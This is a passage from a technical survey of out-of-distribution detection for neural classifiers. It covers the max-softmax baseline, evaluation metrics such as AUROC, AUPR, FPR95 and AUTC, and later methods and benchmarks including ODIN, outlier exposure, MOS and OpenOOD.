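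With CIFAR-100 the effect is probably much larger. The first version gives an AUROC of 80% against SUN. If the misclassified photographs scored about the same as the SUN scenes, so that $A_{\text{wrong}}$ was 50%, the AUROC for the whole test set would be $0.749 \times 80 + 0.251 \times 50$, or about 72%. A later researcher who counted every test image could correctly get a baseline several points below the published one.

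The film review experiment has a smaller discrepancy. Hendrycks and Gimpel report using 500 product reviews and 1,000 snippets by professional film critics as out-of-distribution examples, alongside the 25,000 reviews of the IMDB test set. With those counts, the out-of-distribution texts would make up about 2% and 4% of the mixtures. The printed base rates are 11% and 28%, which would take roughly 3,000 and 9,000 texts. The AUPR depends on these shares, unlike the AUROC, so anyone who repeats the experiment with the reported counts should expect a different AUPR.

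### The same score on a different network

Hendrycks and Gimpel changed their network for photographs between the first and third versions of the paper. In the first version, they used a wide residual network with 40 layers and a width factor of 2, trained for 31 passes through the data. In the third, they used a network with a width factor of 4 and GELU units, trained for 50 passes. Both versions used the MSP as the detection score.

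The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against Gaussian noise rose from 84% to 97%, and for CIFAR-100 against SUN from 80% to 91%. The detection method was the same in both versions, but gains of this size would look like a breakthrough if a new method had produced them. The network's width, its units and the length of training all changed together, so we can't tell from the two versions which change was responsible.

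Other results barely changed. CIFAR-10 against SUN rose from 94% to 95%. Misclassification detection stayed at 93% for CIFAR-10 and rose from 86% to 87% for CIFAR-100. Changing the network therefore affected some results much more than others, and the results on familiar images were a poor guide to how much the results on noise would change.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar detection either. The two MNIST notebooks use classifiers of the same size, but the second, for the abnormality module, also learned to reconstruct its input as it trained. The first misread 148 of the 10,000 test digits and the second 146. On greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs the AUROC was 94.5% for the first and 97.8% for the second, and on notMNIST it was 83.7% and 86.9%. On Omniglot and Gaussian noise the second did slightly worse. The paper's tables give one value for each pair, with no range over repeated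 training runs. If two detectors were measured on different networks, a lead of two or three points may not show that one is better.

### What Hendrycks and Gimpel advised

Hendrycks and Gimpel write that future research "need not use the exact values from this paper", because machine-learning systems change and evaluation needn't be tied to particular architectures and datasets. They say researchers should instead compute the MSP on their own classifier and compare their new score with it. Both scores then use the same network, so any difference in performance must come from the scores. The advice works less well for methods that change how the network is trained, since these have no single classifier on which to compare both scores.

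Hendrycks and Gimpel also ask researchers to test on a variety of tasks and architectures, because demonstrations on images alone may not carry over to other kinds of network. They suggest MNIST, CIFAR, IMDB and tweets as a basic set. Their own results support this concern, since the same score gave results from 61% to 100% depending on the data.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also want papers to report the classifier's accuracy along with the AUROC and AUPR. Their extreme example is a classifier that is always wrong. If errors are the positive class, every test example is a positive, so the AUPR for detecting errors is 100% regardless of the scores. Readers also need the accuracy to interpret out-of-distribution results when a paper leaves out misclassified examples, because a bad classifier would have more of its hard cases removed.

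### Other tests of the same period

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) thresholded softmax probabilities in a test with unfamiliar images a year before Hendrycks and Gimpel did. They used this as a comparison for their own method, OpenMax. OpenMax averages the activations just before softmax over the correctly classified training images of each class, then uses an input's distance to these averages to estimate how likely the input is to belong to no known class.

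They tested networks that others had trained on ImageNet's 2012 classes. The in-distribution data were 50,000 photographs from those classes. The out-of-distribution data were 15,000 photographs from classes that ImageNet had used in 2010 but dropped by 2012, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial pictures made to produce confident predictions. The dropped classes are much like held-out classes, because their photographs come from the same project as the in-distribution ones.

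Bendale and Boult found that a threshold on softmax probabilities helps somewhat but is a "relatively weak tool", whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel called simple softmax statistics surprisingly effective. The choice of data explains at least part of the disagreement. Bendale and Boult's tests included fooling images, which are built to deceive the network into giving a high softmax probability, so a detector based on that probability is bound to miss many of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel used no such images.

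Bendale and Boult also excluded adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures with tiny changes that make a network mislabel them. OpenMax would catch most of them if the false label were far from the true one, such as a shark labelled as a baseball, but miss them if the false label were another kind of shark. The result would therefore depend mainly on which images they chose to make, and they knew of no meaningful distribution to sample from. The same objection applies, in a milder form, to every choice of out-of-distribution dataset. For example, there is no rule for choosing whether to test a digit classifier on notMNIST, where the MSP gets 85%, or on uniform noise, where it gets 99%.

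Two months after the baseline paper, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used the same kind of test for a different purpose in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They recommend training about five networks from different random starting points and averaging their probabilities. To check whether such an ensemble is less certain about unfamiliar inputs, they evaluated it on a completely different dataset from its training dataset. Their dataset pairs included MNIST with notMNIST, and SVHN's house numbers with CIFAR-10.

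Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the entropy of the predictions, which should be high on the unfamiliar dataset. This is a stricter criterion than AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier fails it, with an average top probability of 92% on notMNIST, despite an AUROC of 85%. OpenMax was evaluated with the F-measure, which combines precision and recall at a single threshold and so depends on the threshold chosen. The three groups ran similar experiments within about a year of each other, but their results can't be compared directly because they used different measures.

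## The metrics: AUROC, AUPR and the false positive rate at 95% recall

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor way to compare detectors when one kind of input is rare. Suppose a post office's digit reader receives 10,000 characters, of which 100 are letters. A detector that accepts every character is 99% accurate but catches no letters. Hendrycks and Gimpel avoid accuracy for this reason.

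Accuracy also depends on a threshold, and someone who publishes a detection score can't know which threshold its users will need. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore chose AUROC and AUPR, which summarize performance across all thresholds. FPR95, which became common later, measures performance at a single threshold.

### Which class is positive

Before computing any of these, someone has to call one class "positive". A true positive is then a positive input that the detector assigns to the positive class, and a false positive is a negative input that it assigns there. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, the basic rates are:

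| Quantity | Formula | With ID positive | With OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of ID inputs accepted | share of OOD inputs flagged |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of OOD inputs accepted | share of ID inputs flagged |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of accepted inputs that are ID | share of flagged inputs that are OOD |

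AUROC, the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, is also the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It doesn't matter which class is positive. Making OOD positive means reversing the sign of every score, and

$$P(S_{\text{ID}} > S_{\text{OOD}}) = P(-S_{\text{OOD}} > -S_{\text{ID}}).$$

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. It can be computed with ID inputs as the positive class (AUPR-In) or with OOD inputs as the positive class (AUPR-Out), and the two values usually differ. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. With ID inputs as the positive class, it is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts as ID when it accepts 95% of ID inputs.

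### Nine inputs by hand

Suppose five digits score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and four letters score 0.92, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40. Each row below shows the result of setting the threshold at that row's score.

| Threshold | Input with that score | Digits accepted | Letters accepted | Precision, digits positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | digit | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 1/1 |
| 0.95 | digit | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 2/2 |
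| 0.92 | letter | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 2/3 |
| 0.90 | digit | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 3/4 |
| 0.70 | digit | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 4/5 |
| 0.65 | letter | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 4/6 |
| 0.60 | digit | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 5/7 |
| 0.50 | letter | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 5/8 |
| 0.40 | letter | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 5/9 |

AUROC compares each of the five digits with each of the four letters, which makes 20 pairs. The digits at 0.99 and 0.95 score higher than all four letters, those at 0.90 and 0.70 score higher than three each, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. The digit scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 80%.

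With digits as the positive class, a threshold of 0.70 accepts four of the five digits and one of the four letters, so the false positive rate at 80% recall is 25%. To accept at least 95% of five digits, the detector has to accept all five. That requires lowering the threshold to 0.60, which accepts two of the four letters, so FPR95 is 50%.

People usually estimate AUPR by average precision, which is the mean of the precisions at the rows where a positive input appears. With digits positive, it is

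$$\tfrac{1}{5}\left(\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{4}{5} + \tfrac{5}{7}\right) \approx 85\%.$$

With letters positive, the count starts from the lowest score and gives

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{4}{7}\right) \approx 83\%.$$

A random detector would get about 56% and 44%, the base rates.

### Two metrics called FPR95

With letters as the positive class, FPR95 for the same nine inputs is 60% instead of 50%. Flagging at least 95% of four letters means flagging all four, including the one at 0.92, along with every digit below it. Three of the five digits are below 0.92.

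Both numbers appear in the literature under the same name. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that the OpenOOD benchmark and a paper on the ViM detector use "FPR95" for different metrics. They add that some papers never define the positive class.

Recent papers still define false positives differently. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) takes ID as positive and counts accepted OOD inputs, while *MorphSNN* (2026) and *What Information Matters?* (2026) count flagged ID inputs. Copying the first paper's false positive rate into a table from either of the others would therefore compare missed OOD inputs with false alarms.

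### How the test mixture changes AUPR

When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their CIFAR-10 classifier against SUN scenes, the AUPR was 89% with the CIFAR-10 images as the positive class (base rate 33%) and 97% with the scenes as the positive class (base rate 67%).

Which AUPR is higher after correcting for the base rate depends on the correction. Subtracting the base rate leaves 56 points for the CIFAR-10 images and 30 for the scenes. Dividing by it gives 2.7 and 1.4, which keeps the same order. Dividing the gain over the base rate by the largest possible gain reverses the order, with 84% for the CIFAR-10 images and 91% for the scenes. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tried these three corrections on simulated classifiers, and none of them removed the effect of the base rate.

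The base rate can also reverse a comparison between two tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an AUROC of 85% against notMNIST and 91% against all five unfamiliar sources together. The AUPR with digits as the positive class fell from 86% to 76%. Digits made up half of the notMNIST mixture but only a fifth of the pooled mixture.

Hendrycks and Gimpel included AUPR because they thought AUROC "not ideal" when the base rates differ greatly. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for precision with an example of 20 inputs. A classifier that labels 60% of each class correctly has a precision of 60% on 10 positives and 10 negatives but only 33% on 5 positives and 15 negatives, although its accuracy and its true and false positive rates are the same in both cases.

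Richardson and colleagues accept that precision changes but dispute the conclusion that AUROC is misleading. In their simulations, AUROC stayed the same whether positives made up 50%, 10% or 1% of the data, because it depends on the scores within each class and not on the proportion of positives. They trace the opposite view to an aside in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who gave no experiment to support it. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers that call AUPR better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation.

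McDermott and colleagues also prove that the two metrics reward different improvements. Among the nine inputs, two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order: the letter at 0.92 is just above the digit at 0.90, and the letter at 0.65 is just above the digit at 0.60. This is what happens if a better detector swaps the scores in one pair:

| Pair put right | AUROC | AUPR, digits positive | AUPR, letters positive |
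|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| 0.92 and 0.90 | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| 0.65 and 0.60 | 85% | 88% | 89% |

AUROC rises equally in both cases, but AUPR rises more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking. When letters are the positive class, the most suspicious inputs rank at the top, so AUPR gives less weight to a confidently accepted letter. This weighting is awkward for a safety check, because most thresholds would let the letter at 0.92 through.

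McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when the main concern is missing a positive, as in cancer screening, and AUPR when the main concern is acting on a false positive, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive trials. A detector that protects people from wrong labels seems closer to the screening case.

### When one input in a hundred is OOD

Because AUROC doesn't depend on the mixture, it also doesn't show how many alarms will be real. With 100 letters among the 10,000 characters and a threshold that accepts 95% of digits, the detector flags 5% of the 9,900 digits, which makes 495 false alarms. If FPR95 is 20% with digits as the positive class, the detector accepts 20 letters and flags the other 80. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are letters.

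In general, let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, $f$ the share of ID inputs flagged, and $m$ the share of OOD inputs missed. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

On a benchmark with equal numbers of digits and letters, the same detector at the same threshold would be right in 94% of its alarms. Even an FPR95 of zero would barely reduce the difference, because the detector would flag 100 letters alongside the 495 digits, and 17% of its alarms would be right. For half of its alarms to be right while it still catches 80 letters, it could flag only 80 digits. It would then have to accept 99.2% of the digits, and FPR95 doesn't measure performance at that threshold.

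The detector's accuracy is 94.85%, lower than the 99% a detector would get by never flagging anything. It is still useful, since it cuts the share of letters among accepted characters from 1% to about 0.2%. Whether that is worth 575 manual checks depends on how much work the checks take and how much harm the mistakes cause.

### Equal AUROC, different FPR95

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different FPR95. Suppose detector A scores 90% of digits above every letter and the other 10% below every letter, while detector B scores 10% of letters above every digit and the rest below every digit. In both cases, a random digit scores higher than a random letter 90% of the time.

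To accept 95% of digits, detector A has to lower its threshold into the low-scoring 10%, where it also accepts every letter. With digits as the positive class, its FPR95 is therefore 100%, and detector B's is 10%. With letters as the positive class, the values switch to 10% for A and 100% for B.

Something like detector A has occurred in practice. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the retitled version of their ODIN paper, tested the MSP on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100. These are the results for two of their OOD sources, with ID positive for FPR95:

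| OOD source | AUROC | FPR95 | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 84.3% | 99.2% | 15.4% |
| cropped LSUN scenes | 80.3% | 74.0% | 27.6% |

The noise has the better AUROC, but its FPR95 is worse than the 95% that random scores would get. The noise images probably all had similar scores, below most of the photographs but above the least confident 5%. Detection error is the lowest error rate at any threshold when ID and OOD inputs are equally common. It is lower for the noise because the threshold can be set just above the noise images' scores, although this also rejects many photographs.

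The choice of metric also affects how large an improvement looks. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on downscaled TinyImageNet images, ODIN cut the FPR95 from 45.6% to 25.5%. AUROC rose by only about one point, from 91.0% to 92.1%, and AUPR with ID as the positive class fell slightly, from 89.7% to 89.0%.

AUROC covers the whole curve, including thresholds nobody would use, while FPR95 depends on a single point on it. Richardson and colleagues advise against comparing AUROCs when the curves cross. If only part of the curve matters, they measure the area under that part, for instance up to a false positive rate of 10%.

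### A threshold set on familiar data

A threshold that accepts 95% of a sample of digits should also accept about 95% of future digits if they come from the same distribution. This gives no reason to expect the same rate for letters, which were not used to choose the threshold.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how much this matters for two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP. SNGP is a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. For each detector, they set one threshold that flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images. They chose a second using CIFAR-100 as validation OOD data, so that the detector flagged CIFAR-10 images at the same rate as it missed CIFAR-100 images.

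| Detector | Data used to set the threshold | CIFAR-10 flagged | TinyImageNet missed | LSUN missed | SVHN missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP | CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Testing ODIN only on TinyImageNet would suggest that it misses about 4% of OOD images, but at the same threshold it misses half of the house-number images from SVHN. Using practice OOD data reduced the misses, but ODIN then flagged almost a fifth of in-distribution images and still missed 17% of the house numbers.

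Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that benchmarks often fit the threshold to each OOD dataset separately, which no one can do with inputs they haven't seen. The objection applies to detection error and to FPR95 with OOD as the positive class, but not to FPR95 with ID as the positive class, because that threshold depends only on the ID data.

Even the 95% is an estimate from a limited sample. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, use a known formula for how much the true false-alarm rate varies around its target from one calibration sample to another. For a target of 5%, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 calibration digits and 1.5 points with 200. They propose "conformal" versions of AUROC and FPR95, which make the measured values more pessimistic so that,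 with a probability the user chooses in advance, they don't overstate the detector's performance.

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to use the same reasoning to choose a more cautious threshold, for example one that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee also covers only ID inputs. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), ID data are enough to control false alarms, but balancing them against misses requires OOD data.

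### Measuring the gap between the scores

AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. If one detector gives every digit 0.9 and every letter 0.1, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, both get perfect results on all three metrics. Most people would prefer to deploy the detector with the wide gap, because a slightly misplaced threshold would make the other one misclassify every digit or every letter.

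Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC, to capture this. AUTC requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the share of ID inputs flagged and the share of OOD inputs missed at every threshold, then average the areas under the two curves. An AUTC of 0 is best, and a detector that doesn't separate the groups gets 0.5.

AUTC turns out to have a very simple form. The area under a curve showing what share of scores lies above each threshold equals the mean score, so

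$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (\bar{S}_{\text{ID}} - \bar{S}_{\text{OOD}})\right),$$

where $\bar{S}_{\text{ID}}$ and $\bar{S}_{\text{OOD}}$ are the mean scores of the two groups, with high scores for ID inputs. For the nine characters, the means are 0.83 and 0.62 and the AUTC is 0.39.

Squaring every score lowers the AUTC to 0.36 without improving detection. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations. This sensitivity makes it hard to compare detectors whose scores have different scales. The energy score, for example, has no upper limit, so someone would first have to map it to the range from 0 to 1, and their choice of mapping would affect the AUTC.

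A better AUTC can also come with more misses. On TinyImageNet, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN (26.4% against 33.6%) but missed more of the images at the 5% false-alarm rate (14.1% against 4.3%). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether a wider gap makes detection more robust. They recommend reporting AUTC alongside the error rates at a single threshold used for every OOD dataset.

Later work takes up parts of this criticism. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, calls the threshold behind FPR95 arbitrary and presents AUTC as an alternative. It also notes that AUTC ignores whether the classifier labels ID inputs correctly, which other proposed metrics try to take into account. For programs that act over time, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) adds the delay before an alarm as a metric, since a detector may separate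 normal from abnormal moments well but take too long to cross its threshold.

### Thresholds that change during use

Another option is to adjust the threshold after deployment, but *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that this can't be done reliably without labels. Two post offices can illustrate the two situations the proof compares. At the first, people have changed pens, and more digits look unusual. At the second, the digits haven't changed, but letters of the alphabet now arrive too, with the same scores as the unusual digits at the first. The two streams of scores are identical, so any method that uses only the scores must choose the same threshold for both.

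Suppose each office wants to flag at most 5% of its digits, and one in twenty characters at the second office is a letter. At both offices, 9.75% of characters now fall beyond the old threshold. At the first office these are all digits, so it has to accept almost half of them to get back to 5%. The same threshold at the second office would catch only about 51% of the letters. This is a worst case, because real letters would rarely resemble unusual digits so exactly.

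A clerk who looked at some of the flagged characters could tell the two situations apart. *ASAT* (2025) uses human labels in this way to keep the share of accepted OOD inputs below a set limit. It recalculates a safe threshold at every step but changes the score itself only after people have identified enough new OOD inputs.

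## How later benchmarks adopted and changed the setup

Most later researchers followed Hendrycks and Gimpel's advice and ran the MSP on their own classifiers as a baseline. They changed much of the rest of the setup, including the networks, the datasets, and whether a detector may see out-of-distribution data before the test.

### ODIN: the same test with an adjusted softmax

Liang and colleagues kept most of the protocol when they introduced ODIN. They trained networks normally on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, used the test images as in-distribution data, and took out-of-distribution images from other datasets and random noise. They reported the MSP's result beside ODIN's in every row of their results tables. They left out text and speech and added FPR95 to the metrics.

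Liang and colleagues took their photographs mainly from TinyImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scenes. They made two versions of each collection to match the 32-by-32-pixel size of CIFAR images, one by cropping each picture and the other by shrinking it.

ODIN changes the MSP in two ways. It divides every logit by a "temperature" $T$ before applying softmax:

$$S(x; T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

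For a DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the output of all earlier ones, they used $T = 1000$. At that temperature all the probabilities are almost equal. With $\bar{z}$ for the average logit, the largest one is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_m - \bar{z}}{T}\right),$$

so the detector ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the average. This is, up to a constant factor, the score that Liang, Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025. The dog of uncertain breed, with logits (10, 10, 1), now gets 0.3343, while (5, 2, 1) gets 0.3341 and the undecided (2, 1.5, 1) gets 0.3335. The plain MSP ranked the dog last. The differences look negligible, but only the order matters for detection.

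The other change is to the image itself. ODIN computes how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\right)$$

The idea comes from adversarial images, which are made with the same calculation to lower the score of the correct label. Liang and colleagues found that the change tends to affect in-distribution images more, which widens the gap between them and out-of-distribution images.

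For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 for cropped TinyImageNet fell from 34.7% with the MSP to 4.3% with ODIN, and AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. CIFAR-100 was harder: FPR95 for shrunken TinyImageNet fell from 82.2% to 44.3%, so ODIN still accepted almost half of the out-of-distribution images. ODIN's $T$ and $\varepsilon$ were chosen separately for each out-of-distribution collection using 1,000 images from it, a practice that later benchmarks stopped allowing.

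Liang and colleagues also measured how much each collection differs statistically from CIFAR-100. The cropped pictures tended to differ more and were easier to detect. For TinyImageNet, ODIN's AUROC was 97.1% on the crops and 90.7% on the shrunken pictures. A crop may show only a patch of fur or wall, while a shrunken picture still shows a whole object or scene, as a CIFAR photograph does. Later benchmarks used this difference to define separate test groups.

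### Outlier Exposure: unfamiliar data in training

In the original protocol, the classifier learned only from in-distribution data. Hendrycks and colleagues relaxed that rule with outlier exposure. They took a trained classifier and trained it a little further on this objective, where $p(x)$ is the list of softmax probabilities for $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[H(u;\, p(x'))\right]$$

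The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct label $y$ a higher probability. The second is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities $u$ and the network's output on an outlier $x'$, and it is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The detection score was still the MSP.

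Hendrycks and colleagues used different outliers for training and testing, because a detector tested on its training outliers would only have to recognize them again. For the CIFAR and house-number networks, they took training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR. For the text classifiers, they used sentences from Wikipedia. They set $\lambda$ with a separate group of outliers that was not part of the test.

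They treated OOD inputs as the positive class and used one for every five in-distribution inputs, so a random detector would get an AUPR of about 17%. These are their averages over ten runs:

| In-distribution data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MSP after outlier exposure | AUPR, MSP | AUPR, MSP after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 98.0 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 90.5 |
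| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 30.1 | 58.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 27.2 | 79.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7 | 97.7 | 49.9 | 91.9 |

The house-number classifier is the closest case here to the digit reader that receives a letter A. Its training outliers were natural photographs, yet it learned to detect emojis and letters from street signs. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried noisy copies of images as outliers, but the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Hendrycks and Gimpel had trained their abnormality module on distorted copies with good results on MNIST, so this failure may depend on the method or the data.

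Outlier exposure is awkward to compare with a new score such as ODIN because it changes the network and needs a large extra dataset. Later benchmarks list methods like outlier exposure separately.

### From ten classes to a thousand

CIFAR photographs are tiny and cover at most 100 classes. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, moved the test to ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs. They assembled four out-of-distribution collections and picked most of their contents by hand to avoid classes that ImageNet includes:

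| OOD collection | What they took from it | MSP, AUROC | MSP, FPR95 (ID positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs of 110 kinds of plant | 87.6 | 63.7 |
| SUN | 10,000 scenes of 50 natural kinds, such as forests and icebergs | 78.3 | 80.0 |
| Places | 10,000 scenes of 50 kinds | 76.8 | 81.4 |
| Textures | all 5,640 pictures of textures | 74.5 | 82.7 |

On average, when the MSP detector accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs, it also accepted 77% of the unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of 95% for CIFAR-10 against SUN, so the MSP's good results did not carry over to this larger test.

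Huang and Li trained the same kind of network on random subsets of ImageNet, with 700 training images per class, to measure the effect of the number of classes. The MSP's average FPR95 rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with all 1,000. One likely reason is that a large set of classes includes many that look alike, which lowers the MSP of familiar images, so the threshold has to be very low to accept 95% of them. An unfamiliar image also has more classes it might resemble.

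Their own method is meant to avoid this by sorting the classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts. Each group has its own softmax and an extra class called "others". A photograph of a truck should go to "others" in the animal group but not in the artifact group, while an unfamiliar image should go to "others" in every group. The score depends on the lowest "others" probability among the groups. The method brought the average FPR95 down to 40.0%.

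Huang and Li also timed the methods on 60,000 images. The MSP took 3.1 minutes, while ODIN took 23.6 because it computes the pixel changes and then runs each image through the network again. ODIN's average FPR95 was 73.0%, four points below the MSP's. Its lead was far larger in Liang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

By 2022 dozens of methods existed, but their inventors had tested them on different networks and datasets. *OpenOOD* put 35 methods into one codebase and ran them under common conditions. It used a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, for every CIFAR classifier and a ResNet-50 for every ImageNet classifier. For methods with adjustable settings, it tried at most five values and chose among them using validation data. Its main weakness was that it ran each method only once.

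*OpenOOD* also divided the unfamiliar data into two groups. Near-OOD data differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD data also differ obviously in style. For MNIST, the near group contains notMNIST's letters and FashionMNIST's small greyscale pictures of clothes, and the far group contains textures, scenes and photographs of objects. These were the MSP's results in *OpenOOD*:

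| In-distribution data | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.9 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | 69.3 | 86.2 |

In the CIFAR-100 row, the MSP did slightly worse on the far group than on the near group, even though the far group includes handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR photographs. "Near" and "far" describe how much the pictures differ from the training data, but a classifier can be confident about a picture that any person would find out of place.

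Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, revised the benchmark a year later. They dropped MNIST and added ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 classes that takes less computing:

| In-distribution data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

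SSB-hard has 49,000 photographs from 980 classes that are in the larger ImageNet collection but not in ImageNet-1K. NINCO has 5,879 photographs that researchers selected by hand.

For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections into near-OOD and far-OOD by content. They found it hard to say which classes count as close to ImageNet's thousand, so for ImageNet they sorted by how well existing detectors did. "Near-OOD" therefore means "difficult" for ImageNet rather than "similar", and their observation that near-OOD detection is harder on ImageNet is true more or less by construction. Version 1.5 of *OpenOOD* counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as far-OOD for ImageNet, which the first version did not. The MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose from 69.3% to 76.0% between the two versions, and much of that rise probably reflects the new test images.

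### The rules of version 1.5

Earlier papers, including ODIN's, had often tuned their detectors on the test data. Zhang and colleagues set aside separate validation data for tuning. For CIFAR-10, this consists of 1,000 in-distribution test images and 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the test data. For ImageNet-1K, it consists of 5,000 in-distribution images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The software picks the settings with the best validation AUROC and uses them for every test dataset.

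Methods that train on outliers must use classes that are absent from the test outliers. This is stricter than removing individual pictures, because it also rules out training on one photograph of a kind of lizard and testing on another. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues built an outlier training set from 597 ImageNet classes. Under these conditions, outlier exposure got a near-OOD AUROC of 94.8% on CIFAR-10. It got 76.4% in the first *OpenOOD*, which had used the whole TinyImageNet training set as outliers without tuning the method for it.

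On ImageNet-1K, all the post-hoc methods (those that compute a score from an already trained classifier) use the same ResNet-50 from a public library, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had recommended. On the smaller datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times. For CIFAR-10's near group, the MSP's standard deviation across runs was 0.25 points and ODIN's was 1.85, so a gap of a point or two there might only reflect variation between runs.

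Version 1.5 also made OOD the positive class, whereas the first version used ID. The AUROCs are still comparable between versions, but the FPR95 values aren't.

Zhang and colleagues also define OOD formally, requiring that for any share $\delta$ below 1, some region of input-label pairs contains more than that share of the OOD distribution and practically none of the in-distribution one. Because the definition covers pairs, a handwritten O that looks exactly like a zero still counts as out-of-distribution for a digit classifier, as the training data never pair that image with the label "O". The definition seems too broad, though, because typewritten 7s also satisfy it if no 7 in MNIST looks typewritten. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count familiar classes with a changed appearance as in-distribution, so their benchmark follows the labels rather than the definition.

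### Where the MSP ranked

No method in version 1.5 was best throughout. These are AUROCs for seven of the post-hoc scores:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
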